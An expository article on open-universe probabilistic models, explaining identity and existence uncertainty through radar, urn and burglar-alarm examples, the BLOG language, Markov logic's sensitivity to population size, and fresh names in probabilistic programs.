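# Open-universe probabilistic models: reasoning about an unknown number of objects

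## Unknown objects and the assumptions that rule them out

An open-universe probabilistic model treats the set of existing objects as uncertain. Aircraft surveillance by radar is the standard example. Each rotation of the radar dish produces a set of blips, none of which identifies an aircraft. Some blips are false alarms, and some aircraft produce no blip on a given rotation. Aircraft also enter and leave the area. An operator who sees four blips on one rotation and five on the next does not know how many aircraft are in the area, or which blips from the two rotations came from the same aircraft.

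The same difficulty arises whenever a system has to infer objects from raw data. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review of attempts to combine the two fields, Russell gives vision, language understanding, web mining and computer security as examples, and remarks that real objects "seldom wear unique identifiers or preannounce their existence". Most formal languages for probability nevertheless start from a list of objects specified in advance.

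### The vocabulary, worked through on one blip

A possible world is one complete description of what exists and what is true of it. In one possible world for the radar, there are two aircraft. The eastern one caused the only blip on the screen, and the radar missed the western one. In another, there are no aircraft and the blip is noise. A probability model assigns every possible world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. (For continuous quantities such as position, the sum becomes an integral.) The probability of a statement such as "at least two aircraft are present" is the sum of the numbers assigned to the worlds in which it is true. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

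A random variable assigns each possible world a value from a set fixed in advance. For example, the number of aircraft is a random variable that equals 2 in the world with the eastern and western aircraft and 0 in the world with the noise.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying them and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. In an invented example, the prior gives probability 0.5 to an empty sky, 0.3 to one aircraft and 0.2 to two. Each aircraft produces a blip with probability 0.9, independently of any other, and a single false blip appears with probability 0.1. The screen shows exactly one blip.

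If one aircraft is up, a single blip can appear in two ways. Either the radar detects the aircraft and no false blip appears (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or it misses the aircraft and a false blip appears (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The likelihood is therefore 0.82. Similar sums give the likelihoods in the other rows.

| Aircraft present | Prior | Likelihood of exactly one blip | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
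| 0 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.0500 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.820 | 0.2460 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.163 | 0.0326 | 0.10 |

The most likely number of aircraft is one, but the posterior also gives a one-in-ten chance that a second aircraft is flying without having produced a blip, and about a 16% chance that the blip on the screen is false. Open-universe models are designed for conclusions like these.

A Bayesian network represents a probability model compactly as a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. For the radar, an arrow would run from an aircraft's position to the position of its blip. The probability of a world is the product of these local probabilities. In the textbook example, due to Judea Pearl, a burglary (probability 0.003) and an earthquake (0.002) can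 each set off a house alarm, which sounds with probability 0.9 if both occur. The world in which all three happen has probability 0.003 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0000054. The network can also generate worlds by drawing a value for each parent, then for its children. Three true-or-false variables make eight possible worlds, and all eight contain the same house and the same alarm.

### Unique names and domain closure

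First-order logic, the standard logical language for objects and relations, allows the set of objects to vary between possible worlds. A possible world in this logic consists of a set of objects, a mapping from names to objects, and the relations that hold among the objects. Two names may map to the same object, and some objects may have no name. Russell states two restrictions that a closed-universe language adds. The unique names assumption requires different terms to refer to different objects, where a term is a name or an expression such as "the father of William". The domain closure assumption requires that no objects exist except those the terms refer to. Under both assumptions, every possible world contains the same objects, one for each term.

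The closed-universe assumptions rule out infinitely many possible worlds even in a language with only two names, A and B, and one relation that may or may not hold between any ordered pair of objects. Under these assumptions there are four ordered pairs, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. The sentence "A is the same thing as B" is false in all 16, but in the open-universe reading it is true in some worlds and false in others.

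In Russell's family example, a system has two facts: Bill is the father of William, and Bill is the father of Junior. A database queried for the number of Bill's children returns two. In first-order logic, the answer is any number from one up. William and Junior may be two names for one boy, which the unique names assumption rules out, and Bill may have other children whom neither fact mentions, which domain closure rules out.

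Decades earlier, Reiter (1981) argued in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* that a database is a first-order theory with three extra assumptions: domain closure, unique names, and the closed-world assumption, which lets one treat a fact as false if it does not follow from the database. Strictly, the answer "two" needs all three. Unique names and domain closure leave exactly three people in the world, but they do not rule out Bill being his own father. The closed-world assumption does, because the database contains no such record.

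The closed-world assumption concerns facts and domain closure concerns objects, but the literature does not always use the terms this way. For instance, *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) uses "closed world assumption" for the idea that all the objects are known in advance, which Reiter and Russell call domain closure.

The two closed-universe assumptions give absurd results when applied to the radar. Under unique names, the terms "the aircraft that caused blip 1" and "the aircraft that caused blip 2" can never refer to the same aircraft, so a single airliner that shows up on ten successive rotations counts as ten airliners. If the language has only terms of this kind, domain closure implies that every aircraft has caused some blip, so the undetected western aircraft cannot exist.

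### Existence, number and identity

*Logical Generative Models for Probabilistic Reasoning about Existence, Roles and Identity* (Poole, 2007) defines existence uncertainty as the question of whether an object that fits some description exists. The object need not have left any direct trace. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives the example of Neptune, which was discovered through observations of Uranus. Uncertainty about how many such objects exist is usually called number uncertainty.

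Identity uncertainty is uncertainty about whether two descriptions refer to the same individual. A textbook section on *Equality* gives the example of wondering whether the delivery person who came at 8 a.m. is the one who came at 1 p.m. In 2002 the citation index CiteSeer reported more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig. Citation strings vary in format and contain errors, and the software failed to recognise many of them as references to the same book.

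These uncertainties can occur separately. An operator may know from the flight plans that exactly two aircraft are in the area but be unable to tell which aircraft produced which blip. If the screen shows only one blip, the operator may be unsure whether an aircraft is there at all, but there is no second observation to match it with.

An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent any of this directly. Suppose its variables include Position1 and Position2, for two aircraft. Every possible world then assigns a value to each variable, so both aircraft exist in every world. The modeller fixed the number of aircraft by drawing the graph. The graph also fixes which aircraft caused which blip. If an arrow runs from Position1 to the position of blip 1, then aircraft 1 caused blip 1 in every world. Only the properties of the listed objects remain uncertain, such as where aircraft 1 is or whether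 it is a jet, and a Bayesian network handles that kind of uncertainty very well.

The obvious fix is to give the network ten slots for aircraft, each with a true-or-false variable Exists, and to give each blip a variable Source whose value is one of the slots or "none". The number of aircraft is then the number of slots for which Exists is true, and two blips come from the same aircraft when they have the same slot as their Source. The network can now represent all three kinds of uncertainty for up to ten aircraft.

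The repair has three drawbacks. With ten slots, an eleventh aircraft has prior probability zero, and no data can raise it. *First-Order Probabilistic Languages* (Milch and Russell, 2007) points out that the modeller must still specify every object that could exist, and must write the distributions so that an object whose Exists variable is false is never the value of a function and never influences anything else. For example, slot 7 has a position even when it is empty, and nothing may depend on that position. Finally, the slot numbers are arbitrary, so the model contains many duplicate descriptions of the same situation. Three distinct aircraft can be assigned to ten slots in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 equivalent ways.

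Poole's objection is more philosophical. Poole argues that propositions should be clear enough for a clairvoyant to settle before we assign them probabilities. If Exists(c) is false, c refers to nothing, so it is unclear what does not exist. Poole accepts Exists(c) when only one possible object could fill the role, but not as a general solution. The objection seems right for anonymous aircraft in interchangeable slots, because "aircraft 7 does not exist" has no meaning outside the modeller's own numbering.

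Sometimes, though, a finite number of spare names is enough. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) turns general rules into statements about particular names before computing anything. Under domain closure, these statements use only the names already in the knowledge base. To capture an open universe, the paper adds k generic names, where k is the greatest depth of nested quantifiers (phrases like "for every" and "there is") in any formula in the knowledge base. The structure of the rules therefore determines the bound, which is better than relying on a modeller's guess about how many objects there will be.

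### From probabilistic logic to BLOG

Attempts to attach probabilities to logical sentences go back to Leibniz and Boole, and Haim Gaifman gave the first rigorous treatment in 1964. Around 1990, Joseph Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus extended it to languages that could express statements such as "an alarm is more likely to be sounding in a burgled house than in one that has not been burgled." Many probability models can satisfy such statements, and it is hard to write enough of them to single out one model.

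A Bayesian network always defines exactly one model, and during the 1990s several groups built first-order languages on that property. Their immediate aim was to avoid repetition. If Pearl's house has neighbours, each neighbour needs its own burglary and alarm variables with the same probabilities, and researchers had been writing loops to generate these variables. The new languages, including Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer's probabilistic relational models, let a modeller state the rule once for all houses. In their basic form, they still required a relational skeleton, an explicit list of the objects of each type.

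Another family of languages replaced conditional probabilities with weights that are multiplied together. In these languages, the number of objects can distort the results even when it is known. Milch and Russell give an example in which 20% of researchers are brilliant, and brilliance raises the chance that a paper is accepted from 0.3 to 0.8. A learning algorithm trained only on researchers with one paper each may include the 20% in the weight that links a researcher to a paper, and the model will still fit those data perfectly. But for a researcher with two papers, the weight applies twice. The probability of brilliance before anyone knows whether either paper was accepted then becomes 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.06. With conditional probabilities, it stays at 0.2. This is a good reason to build open-universe models from conditional probabilities, since the number of objects in them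 varies from one world to the next.

Radar engineers had dealt with blips of uncertain origin since the 1970s, using methods made for tracking, but more general work on uncertain existence and identity picked up around 2000. By Milch and Russell's account, it came as separate extensions to probabilistic relational models. In 1998 Koller and Pfeffer allowed uncertainty about how many objects stand in a given relation to a known one, such as the papers by a given researcher. In 2001 Lise Getoor and colleagues allowed uncertainty about whether a linking object exists, such as a role that connects a given actor to a given film. Hanna Pasula and colleagues then treated the total number of objects of a type as unknown, to work out which citations refer to the same publication. No single syntax covered all of these. Multi-entity Bayesian networks, which Kathryn Laskey and Paulo da Costa described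 in 2005, had a consistent syntax that included Exists variables, but the modeller still had to list everything that might exist.

BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, dropped that requirement. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a formal language for worlds with unknown objects and identity uncertainty, in which a model can add objects to the world as well as set their properties. The paper showed that every BLOG model meeting certain conditions, which rule out circular dependencies, specifies a single probability distribution over worlds with varying and unbounded numbers of objects. A companion paper, *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005), presented a matching kind of graph, which can have infinitely many variables and in which each arrow is active only under a given condition. In such a graph, a blip's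 position can depend on the position of aircraft 1 only in worlds where aircraft 1 caused the blip.

Poole objected to models that begin by drawing the number of objects. He argued that the individuals in a world with five objects have no defined relation to those in a world with six, which makes it hard to ask about any one of them. The number may also depend on what the objects are like. Matching dining chairs tend to come in fours and sixes, while a collection of mismatched chairs could as easily have five. Poole proposed asking whether one object of a type exists, then whether there is another, and so on, so that each answer can depend on the objects already found. He left open whether these issues would cause trouble for BLOG in practice. BLOG does let the number of objects depend on other variables, so a modeller could first draw whether the chairs match and then draw how many there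 are.

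## The BLOG language and how it assigns probabilities to worlds

A BLOG model describes a random procedure for building a possible world. The procedure starts with the objects the modeller knows to exist. Some steps then add more objects, and others set the value of a function on existing objects, such as the colour of a ball or the position of an aircraft. The probability of a world is the probability that the procedure builds it.

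### An urn with an unknown number of balls

*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) opens with the example of an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. An observer draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, four times, sometimes misreading the colour. The balls have no marks, so two blue draws may or may not be the same ball. In the table, ~ means "has the distribution", and each function is declared in the same statement that gives its distribution, which BLOG permits.

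| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `type Color; type Ball; type Draw;` | Declares the kinds of object a world can contain |
| `guaranteed Color Blue, Green;` | Puts two distinct, named colours in every world |
| `guaranteed Draw Draw[4];` | Puts four distinct draws in every world |
| `#Ball ~ Poisson[6]();` | Adds a random number of balls, six on average |
| `random Color TrueColor(Ball b) ~ TabularCPD[ [0.5, 0.5] ]();` | Makes each ball blue or green with equal probability |
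| `random Ball BallDrawn(Draw d) ~ Uniform({Ball b});` | Picks one of the existing balls for each draw, all equally likely |
| `random Color ObsColor(Draw d) if (BallDrawn(d) != null) then ~ Misread(TrueColor(BallDrawn(d)));` | If a ball came out, reports its true colour with probability 0.8 and the other colour with probability 0.2 (`Misread` is shorthand here for that table of probabilities) |

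The line that begins with # is a number statement, which gives the probability distribution for how many objects of a type the procedure adds. The Poisson distribution gives k balls the probability e⁻⁶6ᵏ/k!, so any number is possible, although the chance of more than 15 balls is only about 0.0005. The last three lines are dependency statements, one for each random function. A dependency statement can branch on any first-order condition, and if no branch applies, the function takes the value null. For example, every observed colour is null when the urn is empty, which has probability 0.0025.

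The probability of a complete world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For example, a world might have two balls, the first blue and the second green. The first ball is drawn three times, then the second is drawn once, and the observer reads every colour correctly. The number statement contributes a factor of 0.0446, the colours 0.5², the draws 0.5⁴ and the readings 0.8⁴, so the probability of this world is about 0.00029.

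Answering a question about identity means computing a conditional probability, as for any other query. Suppose the first two draws both look blue, and we want the probability that they were the same ball. With N balls in the urn, the prior probability is 1/N, and averaging over the possible values of N (leaving out the empty urn) gives about 0.21. Both draws look blue with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34 if they are the same ball, and 0.25 if they are different balls. Bayes' rule raises 0.21 to about 0.26, a small change because half of all balls are blue. The model also gives a posterior for the number of balls.

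The expression `{Ball b}` stands for the set of balls that exist, which varies between worlds. The modeller no longer has to keep empty slots from influencing anything, because Milch designed the language so that a distribution may give positive probability only to guaranteed objects, null, or objects in the arguments it receives. A distribution must also treat all non-guaranteed objects alike, so it cannot favour ball 3 because of its number. The numbering has no gaps, so three distinct aircraft can be numbered in only six ways, compared with 720 when there are ten slots.

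BallDrawn is a function whose value is a ball. Milch and Russell point out that many related languages allow uncertainty only about yes-or-no predicates. In those languages, a modeller would need a separate variable for every pair of a draw and a ball, and those variables would all depend on one another because exactly one ball comes out on each draw.

### Objects that generate other objects

In the urn example, one step creates all the balls. Milch uses aircraft tracking to show how BLOG handles objects that other objects produce, such as radar blips.

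The model first draws a number of aircraft. Each aircraft has a state at every time step, made up of three numbers for position and three for velocity. The state at step 0 comes from an initial distribution, and each later state depends on the one before it. Two number statements then create the blips. The first is

`#Blip(Source = a, Time = t) ~ DetectionCPD(State(a, t));`

which applies once for every aircraft a and every time step t, and usually adds either one blip or none. The second,

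`#Blip(Time = t) ~ NumFalseAlarmsPrior();`

applies once per time step and adds the false alarms. A last dependency statement gives each blip a measured position. For a real detection this is the aircraft's true position with some error, and for a false alarm it comes from a default distribution.

Source and Time are origin functions, which link an object to whatever generated it. They get their values when the object appears, with no further random choice. The second statement leaves out Source, so a false alarm has a null source. BLOG does not allow two number statements for the same type to use the same set of origin functions, so a blip's origin values always identify the statement that generated it.

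The chance of a blip depends on the aircraft's state. For instance, a modeller could make detection less likely at long range, so that an aircraft's position affects how many blips exist. The model therefore has to alternate between determining which objects exist and determining their attributes, rather than settling existence first.

Objects can also generate objects of their own type. Milch's example is a population in which each pair of a male and a female has a random number of offspring, who can then have offspring themselves. Each step adds finitely many individuals, but the whole world may contain infinitely many. In BLOG, an expression that would denote an infinite set has the value null, so a model cannot include a uniform draw from an infinite population (no such distribution exists).

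A BLOG model can leave the number of objects open, but it fixes the types of object in advance, because every object in every world must come from a guaranteed-object statement or a number statement, and both require a declared type. The aircraft model, for example, allows for aircraft that nobody listed but has no type for birds, so blips caused by birds can only count as aircraft detections or false alarms.

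### Why each object records its origin

For arithmetic reasons, BLOG represents each object with a record of how it was created, whereas standard first-order logic treats the objects in a world as just numbered tokens.

In the one-blip radar example with a single aircraft, the blip could be a detection of the aircraft with no false alarm (probability 0.81) or a false alarm with the aircraft missed (0.01). A BLOG blip records its source, so these are two different worlds. Exactly one sequence of random choices leads to each world, so the world's probability is a single product. If a world recorded only the number of aircraft and blips, both sequences would lead to the same world, and its probability would be the sum of the two. With dozens of aircraft and false alarms, that sum would have a huge number of terms. BLOG needs sums only for the probability of a statement that is true in several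 worlds.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* illustrates this with an open-universe version of Pearl's burglar alarm. There are one, two or three geological fault regions, with equal probability, and each region has between zero and four houses, also with equal probability. An earthquake may strike each region, a burglary may occur at each house, and each house's alarm may sound. The origin function FaultRegion maps each house to its region. The second region is the object ⟨Region, 2⟩, and the third house in it is ⟨House, ⟨FaultRegion, ⟨Region, 2⟩⟩, 3⟩. The notation is clumsy, but a house's name records in full how the house was generated.

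This model is small enough to count its worlds by hand. A house has two yes-or-no variables and so 4 possible configurations, which means that k houses have 4ᵏ. Summing over zero to four houses gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. The earthquake variable doubles this, so one region has 682 configurations. The number of worlds with non-zero probability is therefore

682 + 682² + 682³ = 682 + 465,124 + 317,214,568 = 317,680,374.

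The probability of any one of these worlds is still easy to calculate. One such world has one region and one house, and the earthquake, the burglary and the alarm all occur. In Pearl's fixed network, those three events together had probability 0.0000054. The open-universe version multiplies this by 1/3, the probability of one region, and by 1/5, the probability of one house, which gives 0.00000036.

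If the number of regions follows a Poisson distribution instead of a bounded one, there are infinitely many possible worlds. It is then impossible to enumerate them all, but the same rule still gives the probability of each one.

### Parents that change from world to world

An ordinary Bayesian network gives each variable the same parents in every world. The observed colour on the first draw does not fit this pattern because it depends on the true colour of whichever ball was drawn. Its possible parents are the colours of infinitely many balls, but only one of those colours affects the observation in any one world.

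Contingent Bayesian networks, the graphs with conditional arrows that Milch and colleagues introduced alongside BLOG, can represent this. The arrow from the colour of ball 3 to the observed colour is active only if ball 3 is drawn. Milch and Russell draw the same kind of graph for citations. The text of a citation could depend on the title of any publication, but at most two arrows into it are active at once: one from the variable that picks the cited publication and one from that publication's title.

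*Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) gives a more formal definition. Each variable has a set of possible values and a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree tests the values of other variables, and each leaf holds a probability distribution, which may depend on further variables. In the paper's example, a radar has detected either a helicopter or a fixed-wing plane. A helicopter may produce a characteristic flash in the radar signal, depending on its rotor length, and a plane sometimes produces the flash too. The tree for the flash tests the type of aircraft first and uses the rotor length only on the helicopter branch. The type of aircraft is a switching parent, because its value determines which other variables the flash depends on.

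An assignment of values supports a variable if it contains everything needed to follow that variable's tree to a leaf and find its distribution. Knowing that the aircraft is a plane is enough to support the flash variable, but if it is a helicopter, the assignment must also include the rotor length. An assignment that supports every variable in it is self-supporting, and its probability is the product of one factor per variable. If half of all such aircraft were planes and a plane flashed one time in ten, the partial world "a plane that flashed" would have probability 0.05, with no rotor length needed. Sampling algorithms for BLOG depend on being able to leave out irrelevant variables in this way.

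Conditions on arrows also allow the direction of a dependency to vary between worlds. Milch describes a hurricane that will strike two cities, A and B, in an unknown order. Damage in each city depends on how well it prepared, and the second city takes the damage to the first into account when it prepares. Damage in A therefore influences preparations in B if A is hit first, and damage in B influences preparations in A if B is hit first. Without the conditions, the graph has a loop from damage in A to preparations in B, damage in B, preparations in A, and back to damage in A. No world contains the whole loop, because one part requires A to be hit first and another requires B to be hit first.

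The probabilities then multiply as usual. In one world, A is hit first (0.5), is well prepared (0.5) but suffers severe damage (0.2), and B then prepares well (0.9) and suffers mild damage (0.8). The probability of this world is 0.036.

### When a model defines a single distribution

A BLOG model is guaranteed to define a single distribution under conditions that *Unifying Logic and Probability* summarises as a ban on cyclic dependencies and infinitely receding chains of ancestors. If a cycle were active within one world, a variable would depend on its own value, and the procedure could never choose that value. In the aircraft model, each state depends on the one before it, and this chain of ancestors ends at step 0. If time stretched back for ever, every state would require an earlier one and the procedure would have nowhere to start. A variable may still have infinitely many possible parents,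 as the colour readings do.

No algorithm can check these conditions for every BLOG model. The hurricane example suggests why. A loop is harmless if the conditions on its arrows contradict one another, but those conditions may be arbitrary first-order formulas, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether such formulas are contradictory. A model that passes certain simple syntactic tests is guaranteed to be well formed, but any such test that always gives an answer must also reject some well-formed models.

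Milch proved his results only for discrete BLOG, which leaves out real numbers and vectors. The software accepted continuous variables, but the theorems did not yet cover the aircraft model as he wrote it, because its positions and velocities are vectors of real numbers.

*Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) closed much of this gap. It defines a generalised Bayesian network whose variables can be discrete, continuous or a mixture of the two, and can have infinitely many parents. It proves that a BLOG model represents a unique probability distribution if its dependency graph has no infinite ancestor chain. It also states explicitly how to treat absent objects. If a world has six aircraft, every variable that concerns a seventh must be null.

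The 2018 result does not fully replace the earlier one. Its definition appears to count every arrow that a statement could create, whether or not the statement's condition holds. On that reading, the hurricane model contains a loop, so the theorem does not cover it, although the theory of contingent networks does.

The paper also shows that inference can give a wrong answer even when the model is well defined. Suppose a student is equally likely to be from the United States or India. American grade averages run from 0 to 4 and Indian averages from 0 to 10. In each country, an average has a 1% chance of being exactly the maximum, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the range. A student with an average of exactly 4 must be American, because the continuous part of the Indian distribution gives any single value probability zero. Standard importance sampling, which weights randomly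 generated worlds by how well they fit the evidence, gives an American student a weight of 0.01 and an Indian student a weight of 0.99/10 = 0.099. It therefore estimates the probability that the student is Indian as about 0.91.

The standard method wrongly compares probabilities with densities, which are probabilities per unit of length. When Wu and colleagues ran it on a version of the grades model, it converged to an incorrect posterior. Their algorithm corrects the mistake by counting the density factors in each sample and keeping only the samples with the fewest.

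### Markov logic and irrelevant objects

Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, combine logic and probability without describing a procedure for generating worlds. The modeller writes first-order formulas and gives each one a weight. A standard example has the formulas "if two people are friends, both smoke or neither does" and "if a person smokes, that person has cancer". To score a world, one counts the ways of assigning people to each formula's variables that make the formula true, multiplies each count by the formula's weight, adds the results and takes the exponential of the sum. Dividing a world's score by the total score of all worlds gives its probability.

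*Unifying Logic and Probability* raises the objection that weights learned with one number of objects do not carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change the answer to a query "to an arbitrary extent". For instance, the researcher's probability of brilliance drops from 0.2 to 0.06 when a second paper appears. In a smaller invented model, a region may have an earthquake, and the only formula is "if there is an earthquake, the alarm in house h sounds", with weight 1 and base 2. Each house that satisfies the formula doubles the score of the world. Given an earthquake, a house contributes 2 if its alarm sounds and 1 if it stays silent, for a total of 3. Without an earthquake, the formula is true either way, so the house contributes 2 + 2 = 4. With n houses, the probability of an earthquake is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 4ⁿ).

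This value is 0.43 for one house, 0.05 for ten, and less than one in a trillion for a hundred. Listing more houses lowers it even when no one has checked whether any alarm sounded.

In a directed model such as BLOG's, an unobserved alarm contributes the probability that it sounds plus the probability that it does not. That sum is 1 with or without an earthquake, so houses nobody has checked do not affect the result. The number of objects can still matter in BLOG when other parts of the model depend on it. For example, adding balls to the urn correctly makes it less likely that two draws were the same ball.

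The trouble with weights gets worse when formulas mention different numbers of objects. In a population of n, a formula about one person has n instances, while a formula about pairs has n². *Relational Marginal Problems* (2017) notes that if weights stay fixed as the population grows, the formulas with the most variables often dominate the others completely. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) reports that ordinary learning methods often give extreme probabilities when the test population differs in size from the training population. Its method accounts for population size during learning, and was significantly more accurate on the smokers-and-friends benchmark when the sizes differed.

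Adjusting for size does not always work, however. In *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) studied a network whose behaviour on large populations takes one of three forms. With the formulas fixed, arbitrarily small changes to the weights could produce all three. Dividing the weights by the population size removed this instability, but then the weights had no effect on the network's behaviour as the population grew to infinity. Learning them from data would therefore be of no use for modelling large populations.

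Defenders of Markov logic reply that a modeller can normalise the weights locally, so that they act as conditional probabilities. In the earthquake example this would keep the prior steady, but it does so by turning that part of the network into a directed model. Defenders also argue that the problem is mild in practice, because populations differ far more in size than in how many relations each member has, and because the contributions of irrelevant objects to the scores cancel when one computes a conditional probability. That is plausible for friendship, since a person in a large city may have no more friends than a person in a small town. It is less convincing for an earthquake, which affects every house in the region, and nothing cancels there as long as both the earthquake and the alarms are unobserved.

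Weighted formulas also have an advantage, which Koponen (2025) explains in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*. They can describe influence that runs both ways, as when one person's flu makes another's more likely and the reverse. Both influences operate in the same world, so contradictory conditions cannot break the loop as they do in the hurricane example. Koponen proved that Markov logic networks without quantifiers and a standard class of directed models can each define distributions that the other cannot. Koponen also showed that if the language contains only a single property, such as having the flu, the behaviour of a quantifier-free network converges as the population grows, and the weights determine the limit. Similar large-population results cover much broader classes of directed models. A BLOG modeller who needs mutual influence can often add a hidden common cause,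 such as how severe the flu season is, and let each person's illness depend on that.

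## Unknown objects in general-purpose probabilistic programs

A modeller can also write an open-universe model in an ordinary programming language, without number statements. The program makes random choices as it runs, and a loop that repeats a random number of times creates a random number of objects. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the first significant language of this kind was Pfeffer's 2001 language IBAL. Church, a 2008 language based on the Lisp dialect Scheme, interested cognitive scientists as a way to model complex forms of learning.

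### Programs as distributions over traces

A trace is the record of every random choice the program makes in one run. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of those choices, so the program defines a distribution over traces. Evidence fixes part of the trace, and a query is any yes-or-no question about the trace.

The review's example is a program that rolls three dice. Suppose we know the sum is 13 and want the probability that the second die is even. Each trace has probability 1/216. The dice add up to 13 in 21 traces, and the second die is even in 12 of those, so the answer is 12/21, or about 0.57.

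Every trace of the dice program has three entries. The next program, by contrast, generates n data points on a line, which fall into an unknown number of clusters.

```
k ~ 1 + poisson(2)
for i in 1..k:
    centre[i] ~ normal(0, 10)
for j in 1..n:
    cluster[j] ~ uniform(1..k)
    point[j] ~ normal(centre[cluster[j]], 1)
```

The first line draws the number of clusters, which is three on average and has no upper limit. The first loop gives each cluster a centre. The second loop assigns each data point to a cluster and places it near that cluster's centre. With three data points, a run that creates two clusters makes nine random choices, and a run that creates five makes twelve. To analyse real data, the modeller fixes the `point` entries to the observed values and infers the other variables. The posterior for `k` gives the probability of each possible number of clusters, and the posterior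 probability that `cluster[1]` equals `cluster[2]` is the probability that the first two points have the same source.

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) begins with a small language in which the number of times a loop repeats must be a constant. A compiler can turn any program in that language into a finite graph, much like a Bayesian network. If a program instead draws the loop limit at random from an unbounded distribution, the graph needs infinitely many nodes and the compiler never finishes. Inference is still possible because every run that ends involves only finitely many random choices, so a sampler can run the program and work with the variables created in that run.

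Some runs of a probabilistic program may never end. One of the textbook's programs generates random arithmetic expressions, each of which is a digit, the symbol x, or, with probability 0.3, an operation on two further expressions. Each expression leads to 0.6 new ones on average, so the process is certain to stop. If the probability of an operation is raised to 0.6, the average becomes 1.2. The probability q of stopping is then the smaller solution of q = 0.4 + 0.6q², which is 2/3, so a third of runs never end. BLOG allows a possible world with an infinite population, but a program that builds such a population one member at a time never produces a complete trace.

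### Repeated calls and memoization

In any one BLOG world, every expression has a single value, so f(1) = f(1) is true by definition. In a probabilistic program it can be false, because if f makes a random choice, each call to f(1) makes a new one, and the two results are separate entries in the trace.

The urn from the BLOG section shows how this can give wrong answers even when the program runs normally and its output looks reasonable. Suppose a programmer writes the true colour of a ball as a function, `colour(b)`, that returns blue or green with equal probability. If the program draws ball 3 twice and calls `colour(3)` each time, the ball may be blue on the first draw and green on the second. Two draws of the same ball then both look blue with probability 0.25 instead of 0.34, the same as for two different balls. The colours therefore give no information about whether the draws were the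 same ball, and after two blue readings the probability that they were stays at 0.21 when it should rise to 0.26.

Memoization solves this problem. The first time the program calls a memoized function with a given argument, it stores the result, and later calls with that argument return the stored value. Church provides the operator `mem` to memoize functions, and memoizing every random function gives them the same meaning as in BLOG, where ball 3 has one colour. The mixture program gets the same effect by storing each centre in an array and looking it up.

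A memoized `colour(3)` is the colour of whichever ball the program names 3. The object keeps its identity only if its name stays the same.

### Names for choices and names for objects

Each random choice needs a label, or address, so that a sampler can match corresponding entries when it moves from one trace to another. Van de Meent and colleagues describe an address that resembles the stack trace shown after a crash, which gives the current position in the code and the chain of function calls that led there. In languages such as Gen, Turing and Pyro, the modeller writes the labels, which the program may compute as it runs.

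Objects need names as well, and the simplest are consecutive numbers, as in the mixture program. These work badly when objects disappear. Suppose there are 1,000 data points in five clusters of 200, and the sampler merges cluster 2 into cluster 1. Only the 200 points in cluster 2 join a different cluster, but clusters 3, 4 and 5 must become 2, 3 and 4, so another 600 points get new cluster numbers.

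Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, avoid the renumbering by giving each object a fresh name. In their approach, the first part of the mixture program becomes

```
clusters ~ fresh(1 + poisson(2))
for c in clusters:
    centre[c] ~ normal(0, 10)
```

and each data point picks its cluster from the set `clusters`. Mathematically, a fresh name is a random number between 0 and 1. Two independent draws coincide with probability zero, so every object gets a different name. The program keeps the names in an unordered set and stores the centres in a dictionary that it searches by name. To delete a cluster, the sampler removes its name and its centre and reassigns its points. All the other clusters keep their names. Splitting a cluster in two adds one name and one centre, and changes the assignments only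 of the points that move.

### The density of a trace with names

Fresh names make it harder to say how probable a trace is. Creating a name is a continuous choice, which has a density, while later picking an existing name is a discrete choice, which has a probability. The student-grades example in the BLOG section showed what can happen when an algorithm confuses the two. Zaiser and colleagues define density relative to a reference measure that combines ordinary length on the interval from 0 to 1 with a count of the names already in use. A new name then contributes a density and a reused name a probability, even though both are values of the same type.

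BLOG records the origin of each object so that exactly one sequence of choices leads to each world. An unordered set of names lacks this property because it doesn't record the order in which the program drew them. If a trace contains the names 0.27 and 0.81, the program may have drawn either one first. In general, the program could have drawn n names in n! orders, and the density of the set has to account for all of them.

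The factor arises because an unordered set of two names corresponds to a pair of numbers with the smaller one first. Such pairs fill half of the unit square, so a uniform distribution over them must have density 2 to give a total probability of 1. For n names, the sorted lists fill 1/n! of the n-dimensional unit cube, so the density is n!.

Without this correction, the model would be biased against worlds with many objects. Suppose the prior gives one, two and three clusters equal probability. Leaving out the factorial divides their weights by 1, 2 and 6, so after rescaling, the prior becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

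The density also includes a freshness check. The calculation keeps a set U of the names used so far as it goes through the trace. When the program is supposed to have drawn n fresh names, the density is n! if the trace lists exactly n different names and none of them is in U. Otherwise it is zero. For example, a trace with three new clusters but only two distinct names for them has density zero. Zaiser and colleagues compare the check to testing whether an array index is within bounds. A correct sampler never fails the check, so a user who trusts the sampler can turn the check off to save time.

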